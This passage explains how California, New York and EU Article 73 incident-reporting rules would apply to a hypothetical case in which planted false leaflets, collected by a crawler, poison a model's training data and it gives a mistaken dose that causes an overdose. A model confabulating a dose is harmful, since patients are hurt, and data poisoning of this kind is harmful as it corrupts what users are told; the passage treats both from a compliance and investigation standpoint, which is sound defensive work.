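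California's law is much narrower and covers "critical safety incidents", such as harm from a catastrophic risk, or injury caused by losing control of a model or by unauthorised changes to its weights. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from specific dangers such as help making biological weapons. One patient's overdose after a confabulated or mistaken dose wouldn't meet that definition.

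California's law would probably apply to sabotage if someone broke into the developer's systems, altered the weights and caused an injury. But posting false leaflets for a crawler to collect probably doesn't count as an unauthorised change to the weights, because the developer does the training itself. New York's law largely follows California's, so an ordinary false statement is unlikely to require a report there either.

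Where Article 73 does apply, the deadline may pass long before anyone can finish a removal test. Providers may submit an incomplete first report that lists the cause as undetermined. They must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. The European Commission's examples include overwriting training data and changing log files. A developer that finds the forty leaflets should therefore preserve the original data and model, and run the removal test on copies.
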